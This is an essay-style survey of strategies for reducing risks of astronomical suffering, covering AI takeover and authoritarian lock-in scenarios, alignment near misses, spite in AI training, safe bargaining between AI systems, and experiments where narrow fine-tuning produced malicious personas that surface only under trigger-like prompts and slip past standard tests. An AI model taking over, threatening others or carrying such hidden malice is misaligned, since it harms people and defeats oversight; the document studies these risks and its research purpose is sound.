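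Tomasik used "cause robustness" in a sense closer to DiGiovanni's, to mean looking for actions with broadly positive effects across a wide range of scenarios. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) explains that policy analysts similarly call options robust if they do reasonably well across many plausible scenarios. But an option that does well in every scenario on a list can still do badly in one that nobody thought to include.

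Strong evidence for an intervention's effect doesn't make the intervention robust either. Tomasik describes people who prefer malaria prevention or vegetarian outreach to more speculative causes because they think the scientific evidence at least assures them of doing some good. He sees value in this, partly because studying the details can teach lessons that apply elsewhere. But he asks how they can know that these interventions are good on balance without considering the long-run and speculative effects.

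A trial of bednets can show that fewer people catch malaria, which in Leskelä's framework is evidence that the target moves as intended. Someone who only wants to reduce malaria over the next few years may need little more evidence than this. But the trial does not answer Greaves's question about population size, which matters to someone concerned with the whole future.

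## Targeted interventions

Nobody can test how an intervention will affect the whole future, so some researchers describe one pathway that could lead to an s-risk and look for a step they can block while changing as little else as possible. DiGiovanni calls such interventions targeted, and describes the difference between targeted and broad work as a matter of degree.

In one pathway, a sadist rises to the top of a government or company and gains control of a very capable AI system, perhaps by stealing it. They use it to watch the population and crush any opposition. Once nobody can remove this dictator, they can inflict suffering for as long as they like.

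To design an intervention, we would ask which of these steps the harm depends on, which of them anybody can affect today, and what else the intervention would change. Keeping cruel people out of power would mean reforming politics everywhere. Making AI systems harder to steal is a much smaller job. DiGiovanni suggests that developers could secure their systems against hackers and strengthen their internal checks so that no one person can take control. Developers already have commercial reasons to do this, which makes them easier to persuade but also means that an outsider's encouragement may change little.

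The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes research that is targeted in the same sense. This research covers the personas of AI models and safe Pareto improvements (ways of bargaining that all sides prefer to the default).

### Fewer variables, fewer ways to backfire

DiGiovanni thinks targeted interventions are generally less likely to backfire because they involve only a few factors, which are relatively easy to understand. Suppose each factor a project changes has an independent 5% chance of causing a harm that outweighs the project's benefit. A project that changes two factors has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such harm, while a project that changes twenty has about a 64% chance.

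This calculation counts only the variables that a project changes directly, and those variables affect others. Better security at one AI company is a small change, but it also affects who controls AI if it helps the company stay ahead of its rivals or persuades a government to take the technology over. Any intervention that prevents an s-risk changes almost everything that happens afterwards. Most of those changes have no foreseeable direction, like the ones that follow from helping the old lady across the road. But the argument is about systematic side effects, and an intervention can have many of those even if it directly changes only one variable.

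A targeted intervention also does no good unless the pathway is real and the intervention's designers have described it correctly. The dictator has to be a serious possibility. The theft has to be a necessary step, so that a would-be dictator can't build a similar system instead. The security measures have to work, and they have to be measures that others wouldn't have introduced anyway. If each of these conditions has a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only 24%. DiGiovanni warns that people who rely on one specific model tend to overestimate how effective their intervention is, because they may have missed a crucial factor.

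A mistake about the pathway can do harm as well as waste money, because an intervention against an imaginary danger still has side effects. Suppose a project prevents 100 units of suffering if the pathway is real, and causes 2 units whether it is real or not. If the pathway has a 10% chance of being real, the project prevents 8 units in expectation. If the chance is 1%, it adds one unit. The project does more harm than good if the chance is below 2%, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell 1% from 10% for a pathway that nobody has observed.

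Opponents can also cancel an intervention's benefit. DiGiovanni imagines somebody lobbying governments against space exploration to reduce incidental s-risks, while others lobby for it because they want an advanced civilisation across the galaxy. If the campaigns cancel out, both sides have wasted effort they could have saved by compromising.

### Aiming at near-term lock-in

A pathway that takes a million years to unfold offers many more opportunities for error than one that takes twenty. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) suggest finding short pathways by looking for cases where the world may soon settle into one of two persistent, or locked-in, states of very different value. The intervention would then try to influence which state that is.

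Greaves and MacAskill's most obvious example is extinction, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. By 2012, NASA had spent $71 million on the Spaceguard Survey and tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Few projects that affect the distant future have a causal model as well understood as that of tracking asteroids. But the approach also requires us to know which state is better, and here Greaves and MacAskill assume that people's lives will on average be well worth living. Someone mainly worried about s-risks may doubt this, because the survivors could settle space and cause suffering there. For that person, tracking asteroids has good implementation robustness but doubtful outcome robustness.

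Greaves and MacAskill therefore also consider persistent states in which a large civilisation survives. In one, a superintelligent AI takes over and pursues its own goals. In another, an authoritarian country is the first to build a superintelligent AI and uses it to dominate the world. An AI police force prevents rebellions, an AI army makes a coup impossible, and the leader passes power to an AI successor with the same ideology. The successor can avoid death by copying itself, so the regime could last as long as civilisation does.

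Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, lists four factors that determine the expected value of such strategies:

- **Importance:** how much better the favoured state is than its alternative.
- **Tractability:** how much somebody can raise the probability of reaching it.
- **Persistence:** how long the world would stay in it.
- **Complement persistence:** how long the world would otherwise have stayed out of it.

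Complement persistence, or how long the world would otherwise have stayed in the worse state, is easy to overlook. Suppose that each century the world has a probability *a* of falling out of the better state and a probability *b* of escaping the worse one. If we put the world in the better state today, the difference this makes is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b* every century, and the sum over all centuries is 1/(*a* + *b*). When both probabilities are 1%, the benefit is worth 50 centuries in the better state. Making the better state a hundred times more stable, so that *a* is 0.01%, only raises this to about 99 centuries, because the world would probably have escaped the worse state anyway.

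Tarsney uses the term "exogenous nullifying events" for events that undo a difference that would otherwise last. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper presents them as the main threat to strategies of this kind. For example, someone might prevent a dictatorship this century, but a similar one might arise in the next.

In Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead, although Tarsney notes that it stayed significantly above chance. He knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Targeting lock-in therefore removes most of the forecasting problem if lock-in is a few years away, but if it is forty years away, we would still have to forecast well beyond the range in which experts have done best.

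Tarsney finds that the case for trying to influence the far future looks robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. But he uses his models to estimate whether a benefit would last and how large it would be. He assumes precise probabilities, and he assumes that supporters and sceptics disagree mainly about the benefit's size and persistence, not about harmful side effects. His conclusion therefore gives little reassurance to someone who worries that an intervention might lock in the wrong thing.

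### Valuing the states and steering between them

Forethought points out that a contingent and lasting effect is useful only if people can also predict how it will change the expected value of the future. In his essays on unawareness, DiGiovanni calls a focus on lock-in one of the strongest strategies in theory but doubts that we can make this prediction.

DiGiovanni doubts that we can tell which state is better, because our descriptions of the states are so coarse. Forethought makes a similar point while defending the strategy, noting that futures directed by humans probably vary dramatically in value, even when they are equally easy to imagine today. DiGiovanni adds that the comparison may depend on how each kind of civilisation would treat aliens. If aliens care less about suffering than we do, human settlement could limit the harm they cause. But settlement could also lead to war with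 them. He also mentions acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who never communicate but can predict one another's decisions.

We can partly avoid this problem by comparing states that differ in fewer ways. A future under a sadistic dictator is much easier to compare with an otherwise similar future under an ordinary dictator than all human futures are with all AI futures, which is a very hard comparison. People with almost any moral view would prefer the ordinary dictator. This is an advantage of working on s-risks specifically.

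We would still have to steer the world towards the better state, and DiGiovanni doubts that we can do this reliably either. Nobody has experience of shaping the values of a superintelligent system. Pushing the world away from one bad state can also push it towards another. For example, helping democracies build superintelligent AI first, in order to prevent authoritarian entrenchment, could speed up the race between developers. DiGiovanni explains in an earlier survey that racing developers have less reason to spend time on safety measures against unlikely disasters, since these measures don't improve ordinary performance. An intervention that reduces the risk of an authoritarian future could therefore increase the risk of an AI takeover.

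Somebody might reply that betting on lock-in is worthwhile anyway, because if the future is too chaotic to influence, we lose nothing by trying. DiGiovanni answers that our actions could well have a large and lasting effect, and that the main problem is that we can't tell whether it would be good.

Vinding is more optimistic. Ajantaival cites his argument that people can be very uncertain about outcomes without being equally uncertain about strategies. In business, politics and games, nobody can foresee exactly what will happen, but some strategies work well in many situations. A chess player can't predict the final position but knows that protecting the king is usually wise. However, chess players know this from a great many finished games, and nobody has seen how even one lock-in on a cosmic scale turned out.

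### AI alignment as a test case

AI takeover is a possible near-term lock-in, and alignment research is an attempt to prevent it. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that superintelligent AI could both cause s-risks and help prevent them.

Alignment could help prevent suffering because an uncontrolled AI might run simulations in which minds suffer and, according to DiGiovanni, might be especially willing to start conflicts that lead to suffering on a large scale. If alignment succeeds, the people in charge will also be better able to think carefully about how to settle space without causing suffering as a by-product.

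But they may not use that opportunity well. DiGiovanni isn't sure that agents with ordinary human values would avoid causing great suffering to digital minds. He compares this possibility to slavery, in which slaveholders caused enormous suffering largely because they gave their victims no moral consideration. A future civilisation might need huge numbers of digital workers. An s-risk of this kind is unlikely if it is cheap to design workers who can't suffer, but if it is expensive, people who don't care about digital minds may not pay for it. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could lock in our moral blind spots.

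DiGiovanni sees some reason for optimism in the historical tendency for people to extend moral concern to more beings, and in the argument that digital minds designed to be happy may be more productive. An AI with unrelated goals would have no tendency to widen its moral concern, but it would also not want to fill the galaxy with life for its own sake, which some humans want to do.

Alignment could also help malevolent people, because an AI that reliably does what its operators want will do so for cruel operators too. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) summarises an argument by Friederich that, once AI is vastly more capable than humans, this kind of alignment gives almost absolute power to whoever controls the AI, which could lead to stable totalitarianism. DiGiovanni cites research showing that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, so people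 who want to cause suffering may be unusually good at manipulating others and unusually keen to gain power. If their AI were misaligned, it would probably disempower them along with everyone else.

This danger depends on who gains control, so better security and stronger checks inside AI companies could reduce it without any change to alignment research. The danger of a near miss is harder to separate from alignment.

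### How a near miss happens

A complete failure of alignment would probably leave an AI indifferent to suffering, whereas a near miss could leave it seeking suffering. This could happen as follows:

1. Developers who want an AI to reduce suffering have to give it some way of recognising suffering and make its choices depend on what it recognises.
2. They make a small mistake. The AI still recognises suffering and its choices still depend on it, but in the wrong way.
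3. If the AI is too powerful for anyone to correct, it uses all its abilities to pursue the mistaken goal.

Tomasik gives two examples in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. In "SignFlip", an AI contains a perfect representation of what humans value, but a stray cosmic ray or a programming error puts a minus sign in front of it. The AI then fills the galaxies it can reach with whatever humans consider worst. The outcome is worse the more accurately its designers described human values. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask an AI to create as many happy beings as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates beings with severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik expects much less suffering per unit of resources in this case, because the AI isn't trying to cause it.

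He also describes a real case in which a small error reversed the meaning of an instruction. In 2016, John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email that warned of an attempt to hack his account. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real. Charles Delavan replied that it was "legitimate" and that Podesta should change his password. He had meant to type "illegitimate", and the mistake gave the hackers access to the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

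Tomasik calculates how unlikely a sign flip would have to be before making an AI care about suffering is worthwhile. Suppose that by default the future will contain one millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that cares about suffering can at best prevent that millionth, but if the sign of its concern flips, it creates the maximum. With the maximum set to 1 and the probability of a flip written as *p*, the expected suffering is at least *p* if the AI cares about suffering and 0.000001 if it doesn't. Giving the AI this concern therefore does more harm than good in expectation whenever *p* is greater than one in a million.

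People who want to maximise something rare, such as paperclips, don't have the same problem. The future will contain few paperclips by default, so an AI that tried to minimise them would have little to destroy.

The one-millionth figure is invented, and the threshold depends on it. If the default were a thousandth, the concern would be harmful only when *p* exceeded one in a thousand. Developers could also reduce *p* by using error-correcting memory or having independent teams specify the AI's goals. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled opinion on its conclusion. He suspects it is quite positive for people who can research such problems further to care about suffering, but he is less sure about trying to write that concern explicitly into an AI.

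A flipped sign is also an odd model of how present-day AI systems go wrong, since nobody writes those systems' values as a formula. Experiments on emergent misalignment may be more relevant. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how models trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour often adopt malicious personas more generally. In one of its case studies, models did so even when the training data contained no misaligned behaviour. So a modest change in training can make a model malicious instead of incompetent. But a malicious persona is very different from a stable goal of causing as much suffering as possible.

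### Whether more alignment research helps

Tomasik argues that near misses would hardly ever happen without alignment research, because nobody would be pointing AI towards human values, and that they wouldn't happen with perfect research either. The risk must therefore peak somewhere in between, and whether further research reduces it depends on which side of the peak we are on.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers make an AI's choices depend on human values, and a 10% chance that they then get the values dangerously wrong. The probability of such a near miss is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. If further research raises the 50% to 80% and lowers the 10% to 7%, the probability rises to 5.6%. If the research instead lowers the 10% to 5%, the probability falls to 4%. Better alignment reduces the risk only if the drop in the error rate more than offsets the increase in attempts.

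Those who think alignment research reduces s-risks overall can reply that the safe end of the curve, where an AI's choices don't depend on human values, is no longer an option. Companies want AI systems that do what customers ask, so they will train them on human preferences even if nobody worries about the long-term future. Suppose the chance that an AI's choices depend on human values is already 95%. Alignment research can then raise that chance only slightly, and will mostly make errors rarer. If it raises the chance to 97% and lowers the error rate from 10% to 8%, the probability of a near miss falls from 9.5% to about 7.8%.

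This seems to be the best reply to the near-miss objection, although it depends on how AI systems acquire their goals. It doesn't answer the other objections, because an AI that has learned human values without error might still create enormous numbers of digital minds and neglect them, or obey a dictator.

Near-miss risk is also only one part of total suffering risk. Tomasik notes that an AI indifferent to human values would have nothing to stop it simulating minds in unbearable pain if this were useful, whereas an AI with slightly wrong values might at least avoid torture. He doesn't think it is obvious that near misses are worse overall than complete failure or complete success, though he says that outcomes like SignFlip could be bad enough to make them worse even if such outcomes are very unlikely.

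Another common defence of alignment is that it makes separate work on s-risks unnecessary, because aligned AI systems could do the research if alignment succeeds, and nobody would have much influence over the future if it fails. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* disputes this, and gives reducing the race between AI companies as an example of work that would be hard to hand over to AI. The defence also leaves out partial success. DiGiovanni suggests that even if people can't make an AI share human values, they may be able to prevent some s-risks by influencing its preferences in a few coarse ways.

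Tomasik thinks people worried about near misses probably have better options than supporting or opposing alignment research as a whole. They could promote research on avoiding near misses, including work on a principle called separation from hyperexistential risk. The principle is to keep an AI's design far from any design that would produce outcomes worse than extinction, so that no small fault can turn one into the other. For instance, an AI that designs machine parts doesn't need a complete representation of human values. If the sign of its goal flipped, it would produce useless machine parts.

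A funder could support this work and better security alongside alignment research, hoping that the combination reduces s-risks even if alignment alone does not. To be confident that it would, they would need an upper limit on the harm that alignment might do. *Quotes*, a collection of remarks by AI safety thinkers about backfire risks, expresses doubt that anyone can weigh such harms against the benefits without an arbitrary judgement. Research on near misses depends less on weighing harms against benefits, since hardly anybody wants an AI to pursue the opposite of its intended goal, but it will help only if the developers of the most powerful systems use the results.

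## Two targeted designs tested: reducing spite and softening conflict between AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk has worked out two targeted interventions in enough detail for us to check them against both halves of the robustness test. One would make AI systems less spiteful, and the other would change how they bargain so that a failed negotiation does much less damage. Both aim to prevent powerful AI systems from threatening or fighting one another and causing enormous suffering. Reducing spite might also prevent an AI from causing suffering as an end in itself.

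### How training could produce spite

A spiteful person will accept a loss just to hurt somebody else. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This includes vengefulness and hatred of a particular group, but not punishing somebody purely to deter them from doing the same thing again.

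Spite makes an AI more willing to fight. Suppose two AI systems would each lose 50 units in a war. If one counts half of its rival's loss as a gain, it sees a net loss of only 50 − 25 = 25, so it will take risks that an AI indifferent to its rival's losses would avoid. The Center focuses on preferences because agents generally try to keep the ones they have. Reducing spite might therefore have a lasting effect even if alignment fails.

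Training could select for spite in four ways:

- Competition can reward it directly. Suppose developers keep whichever system in a group scores highest. One system has 10 points and its rival has 12. If it can pay 1 point to destroy 4 of the rival's, it wins by 9 to 8.
- Spite can work as a commitment. Others tend to give in to a system if they believe it will fight whatever the cost, so the trait can pay off even if the system seldom has to fight.
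- AI systems can copy it from people, who often retaliate when they have nothing to gain.
- A useful habit can generalise badly. If a threat of harsh punishment works so well that nobody cheats during training, the system never has to carry it out, and training never corrects the harshness.

Most of the proposed remedies follow from these causes. If developers selected systems by their absolute scores, a system that gave up a point to hurt a rival would only lower its own score. They could also reward systems for benefiting others, search for inputs that provoke spiteful responses and penalise those responses, and filter vengeful behaviour out of the examples that systems imitate. Another option is to replace zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills. The Center would make an exception for alignment methods that depend on competition,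 such as training AI systems to debate each other.

Some evidence suggests that training AI systems together changes how they treat one another. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models with cooperative tendencies became opportunistic after ordinary reinforcement learning in groups, and could then exploit even advanced commercial models. But an opportunist harms others for gain, which falls short of wanting to harm them. The Center on Long-Term Risk has tested more directly whether training on games with a fixed total payoff makes models spiteful, but its 2025 review listed this work as unpublished.

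### Whether less spite would do more good than harm

Making an AI less spiteful could backfire if the AI shares human values to some extent. Rivals who see that it is less likely to retaliate may offer it worse deals. The Center acknowledges this risk but expects the effect to be small, because rivals may not know enough about how developers trained the AI to notice the change, or may already have committed to a way of bargaining. The Center also expects the intervention to matter mostly where alignment fails, and we have no reason to protect the bargaining position of an AI that doesn't share our values.

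It concludes that, overall, reducing spite is only moderately more likely to be net positive than net negative, even though the goal sounds obviously good.

Reducing spite in an AI may be harder than choosing to target it. The intervention matters most if alignment fails, but that is also when developers have the least control over an AI's final goals. If motives formed early in training shape those goals, researchers would have to predict which motives a given kind of training produces and what goals they later turn into. If early motives don't matter much, the result depends on what the training rewards and which goals neural networks learn most easily. Changing the rewards then wouldn't help if networks tend to learn some other goal and behave well only during training. The Center isn't confident that anyone can reduce spite in misaligned AI systems, though it thinks that current knowledge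 doesn't rule it out.

Developers would also need a way to recognise spite. An AI that punishes a cheat may be vengeful or may be sensibly deterring future cheating, and the two can look the same from outside. Training based on a crude test could remove deterrence along with spite, which would increase the risk that others exploit the AI.

In Buhler's analysis of sadism, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, the similar goal of reducing sadists' power is not clearly robust in either implementation or outcomes. Implementation is doubtful because work on sadism could spread it. On outcomes, he points out that the available actions rarely reduce sadists' power without changing other factors, some of which may be ones nobody has thought of.

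Buhler also separates sadism from spite, since a spiteful agent wants to thwart others whether or not they suffer. Some spite may be useful for deterring bullies, so we might want to reduce sadism without reducing spite. Surveys suggest the two traits tend to occur together in people, although he isn't sure how much we can infer from this about sadists who aren't spiteful. If the same training produces both traits in AI systems, it may be hard to remove sadism without also removing spite.

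### Why the Center studies personas

In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk looks for research that would teach it something useful in many different scenarios. Nobody knows what kind of AI might become spiteful or sadistic, and the Center's researchers can't examine the future systems that worry them. No specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely either, so they can't easily work backwards from a disaster to the step they should block.

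They chose to study personas, which are collections of traits that tend to occur together. A language model may learn from human writing that people who cheat often lie. If developers then train its assistant character to cheat, it may start lying too, even though nobody trained it to lie. Researchers hope that learning how personas form will help them prevent malicious ones without anticipating every situation in which malice could do harm.

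This makes the research less dependent on any one story about a dictator or a war, but it relies on other assumptions. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) call it a bit of a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. Those systems might have personas so alien that human intuitions don't help much. Some traits might also be so useful that intense enough training always produces them, whatever persona a model starts with. Warncke and colleagues defend the research by saying they don't know of anything else they could study experimentally today that is much more likely to carry over to those systems.

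### A fix that passed the usual tests

People doing persona research can try a fix and see what happens, which is a great advantage over most work on s-risks, but they can still misread the result. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to stop narrow bad training from making a model malicious in general.

One proposed fix is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. To test it, the researchers created 3,000 recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 harmless recipes for other dishes. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the recipes were poisonous. They asked the models eight ordinary questions unrelated to recipes, such as how to make a quick buck, and a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. They sampled 100 answers to each question.

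The models gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. The version of GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes did as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness. But when the researchers asked it how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned. When they said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, one of the researchers, gave the example of a model suggesting that the user steal cargo from ships.

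So the training had made the models malicious even about subjects unrelated to poisoning fish, but only when something in the question resembled the harmful examples.

The researchers found a larger gap when the training data mixed ordinary conversations with code that contained security flaws. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. When they asked it to format its answers like code, the figure rose to 25%.

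Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, a technique from the Center on Long-Term Risk's persona research. During training, developers instruct the model to produce the unwanted behaviour. The instruction can then account for the behaviour, so training is less likely to change the model's general character. When developers remove the instruction, the behaviour should mostly disappear.

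For this test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The Hitler answers all used an unusual format, which the researchers also used when testing the models. Models trained without inoculation gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time, while seven out of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers restored the training instruction, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, the inoculated models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. For some models, even an instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character brought the persona back.

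The fix therefore made the behaviour rarer in ordinary use but more common in certain circumstances. The effect on general misalignment was much weaker. On the usual questions, misaligned answers fell from 11% to 6% with inoculation and rose to 13% when the training instruction was present. A differently worded inoculation worked better, and the persona returned only after prompts very close to the original one.

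Other fixes left less misalignment behind. After the researchers trained a malicious model on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when prompts resembled its original training. Later work listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page combines inoculation prompting with training on clearly safe examples under a variety of ordinary prompts. This reduced the leakage to the level of a model trained only on clean data.

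These were small experiments with supervised training, but they are relevant to s-risks because of how the tests failed. Someone who didn't know about the fish recipes would have had no reason to ask about the sea, and would have concluded from the usual questions that the fix had worked. If an AI might become malicious only in a war with another AI, developers would need to test it in that situation, which they can hardly stage in advance.

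### Safe Pareto improvements

If we can't make AI systems less inclined to fight, we might still reduce the harm they do when they fight, provided that less harmful fighting doesn't make them more aggressive.

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is a *safe* Pareto improvement (SPI) if this holds no matter how the parties would have bargained. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea in his article on separation from hyperexistential risk, the principle for avoiding near misses.

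Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, define SPIs for parties who let representatives bargain for them. Call the original situation Γ, and write Π(Γ) for whatever outcome the representatives reach in it. The parties can instead give their representatives a modified game, Γˢ, with fewer options and different rewards. The modified game is an SPI on the original if, for every party *i*,

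*u*ᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where *u*ᵢ is what the outcome is really worth to that party, whatever the representatives' rewards are. This version allows for the possibility that nothing changes. The SPI is strict if there is also some chance that a party ends up better off.

In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. If both send an army, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one does, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 1. The countries could agree to send their leaders without soldiers. Rival claims would then lead to a harmless stand-off worth 1 to each country, but the countries instruct their commissions to treat it as if it were worth −3.

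The commissions now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Choices that would have started a war now produce a stand-off. Each country makes its instruction conditional on the other's, because if a country sent an army against an unarmed rival, it would gain 5 and the rival would lose 5.

Neither country has to estimate how likely war is. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only that the representatives never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Most interventions against s-risks require many more assumptions.

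### A bargaining example

Two AI systems, A and B, are dividing a resource worth 100. Each demands either 60 or 40. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what it asked for and they share anything left over. If both demand 60, they fight, neither gets the resource, and each loses 50.

They then agree to replace the fight with a limited contest in which each loses only 5, while continuing to bargain as if each would lose 50.

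| A's demand | B's demand | Original result (A, B) | Result with the SPI (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | −50, −50 | −5, −5 |
| 60 | 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 40 | 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| 40 | 40 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

Suppose each system independently demands 60 with a probability of 10%. There is a 1% chance that they fight, and each can originally expect

0.01 × (−50) + 0.09 × 60 + 0.09 × 40 + 0.81 × 50 = 49.

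With the SPI, the −50 becomes −5 and each expects 49.45. If each demanded 60 half the time, they would fight a quarter of the time and each would gain 11.25 from the agreement. In general, each gains 45 multiplied by the probability of a fight, which can't be negative. So even if we have no idea how large the benefit is, we know that neither expects to do worse under the agreement.

All of this assumes that the demands stay the same. When fighting cost 50, A could expect 49 whether it demanded 60 or 40, so it had no reason to become more aggressive. Now that fighting really costs 5, A can expect 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 5 = 53.5 from demanding 60 but still only 49 from demanding 40, so it has a reason to demand more.

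If A acts on this incentive and always demands 60 while B carries on as before, B's expected result falls to 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 5 = 35.5, much worse than the 49 it could expect with no agreement. The chance of a fight rises from 1% to 10%, and the two systems' combined expected loss from fighting is 10% of 10, or 1 unit. The original expected loss was also 1 unit (1% of 100), so A's extra aggression has cancelled the whole benefit of making fights less damaging.

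Both systems can lose even if neither becomes so extreme. With a cost of 5, neither gains by changing its behaviour when each demands 60 about 18% of the time. Each then gets about 48.2 on average, slightly less than when fighting was ten times as costly. An intervention that made AI conflict less costly without keeping demands fixed could therefore leave everyone involved worse off.

### The case that SPIs are unusually robust

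DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives two main reasons for calling SPIs unusually robust. First, the parties don't have to agree on what a fair deal would be, which even very advanced AI systems might fail to do. Second, the SPIs DiGiovanni has in mind leave each side's demands unchanged, so they avoid two ways in which attempts to reduce conflict can backfire. Higher demands would make conflict more likely, and lower demands would make an AI easier to exploit, which is a risk of reducing spite.

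One such SPI uses a surrogate goal. Suppose an AI cares about people, and its rivals might threaten to torture simulated minds unless it gives in. Its designers could make it care slightly more about something worthless, such as whether anyone deletes a certain file. Rivals would then do better to threaten the file, and if a threat failed and they carried it out, nobody would suffer. The AI has to give in to threats against the file just as often as it would have to threats against people. If it gives in less often, its rivals will go back to threatening people.

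Two AI systems could also agree to settle a failed negotiation by simulating a war and honouring the result. A detailed simulation might contain minds that suffer, so the value of such an agreement for reducing s-risks would depend on what was simulated.

An SPI guarantees a benefit only to the bargaining parties, judged by their own standards, so other beings may not benefit. If one party is a malevolent AI, sparing it a war could leave it with more resources for cruelty. Reducing the destruction caused by conflict still seems a good target in most cases, especially when the conflict would involve threats to cause suffering, but the mathematics of SPIs doesn't prove that it always is.

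Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study how often SPIs are available. In the agreements they consider, the players choose between made-up moves, having committed in advance to do something real for each combination. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine moves per player. Letting the players pay each other made such agreements possible much more often and made them more valuable.

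Payments don't always help. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a version in which every outcome except the crash has the same total value, and show that no SPI of this type exists even with payments. (The example with A and B shares this feature. It has an SPI only because a milder contest is available and both systems treat it like the severe one.)

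Even if an SPI exists, the parties must be willing to use it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, model agents that bargain through computer programs and can make their commitments depend on one another's. An agent can write its program so that, if both sides use such programs and their original demands clash, it proposes a better outcome and accepts it if the proposals match. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explain in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that sufficiently transparent agents plausibly each have a reason to adopt strategies that guarantee them at least the deal they like least. In the example, each would get at least 40, even when both demand 60.

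The result relies on stronger assumptions than the definition of an SPI does. The agents commit at the same time, and each can check how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. Each also has to believe that a rival who refuses the SPI won't bargain harder against those who accept it. DiGiovanni thinks the core argument survives without simultaneous commitments, but says this needs more checking. He also says that an algorithm he and his co-authors published in the paper two years earlier needs reworking, because it offers a fallback unconditionally. Rivals then have little to lose by bargaining more aggressively, so the design could backfire.

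The need for transparency is also in tension with part of the case for reducing spite. The Center expects less spiteful AI systems to escape exploitation partly because rivals may not know how spiteful they are. If AI systems become transparent enough to use these SPIs, rivals may well know. The Center's other replies don't depend on secrecy, but somebody who promotes both interventions can't count on rivals' ignorance.

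### How promoting SPIs could undermine them

An SPI doesn't raise anyone's demands by itself, but expecting one might. A driver with generous insurance may take less care, and an AI that expects conflict to be cheap may decide to demand more from the start. Others would foresee this and refuse to take part. DiGiovanni describes two conditions that might reassure them:

- Under participation independence, an AI makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI.
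- Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would have made if it had *known beforehand* that the other side would not take part.

An AI can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, it might demand 60% of a resource whether or not its rival takes part, but only because it expected the rival to take part. If it had known the rival would refuse, it would have demanded 50%.

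This could do serious harm. Suppose developers persuade A that SPIs will make conflict much less harmful, and A commits to always demanding 60. B then refuses the agreement and demands 60 with a probability of 10%, as before. They now fight 10% of the time, and each loses the full 50 when they do. Their combined expected loss is 10 units, compared with 1 unit if nobody had mentioned SPIs to A. Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is necessary to make others willing to take part, but it would prevent this backfire.

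An AI might also refuse an SPI for its own reasons. The obstacles that the Center on Long-Term Risk identifies include the wish to signal aggressiveness, the incentive to demand more, and the problem of choosing between several SPIs. If each AI will accept only the SPI that favours it, they have recreated the disagreement that the SPI was supposed to get around. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments makes SPIs more common but also tends to make the choice between them harder.

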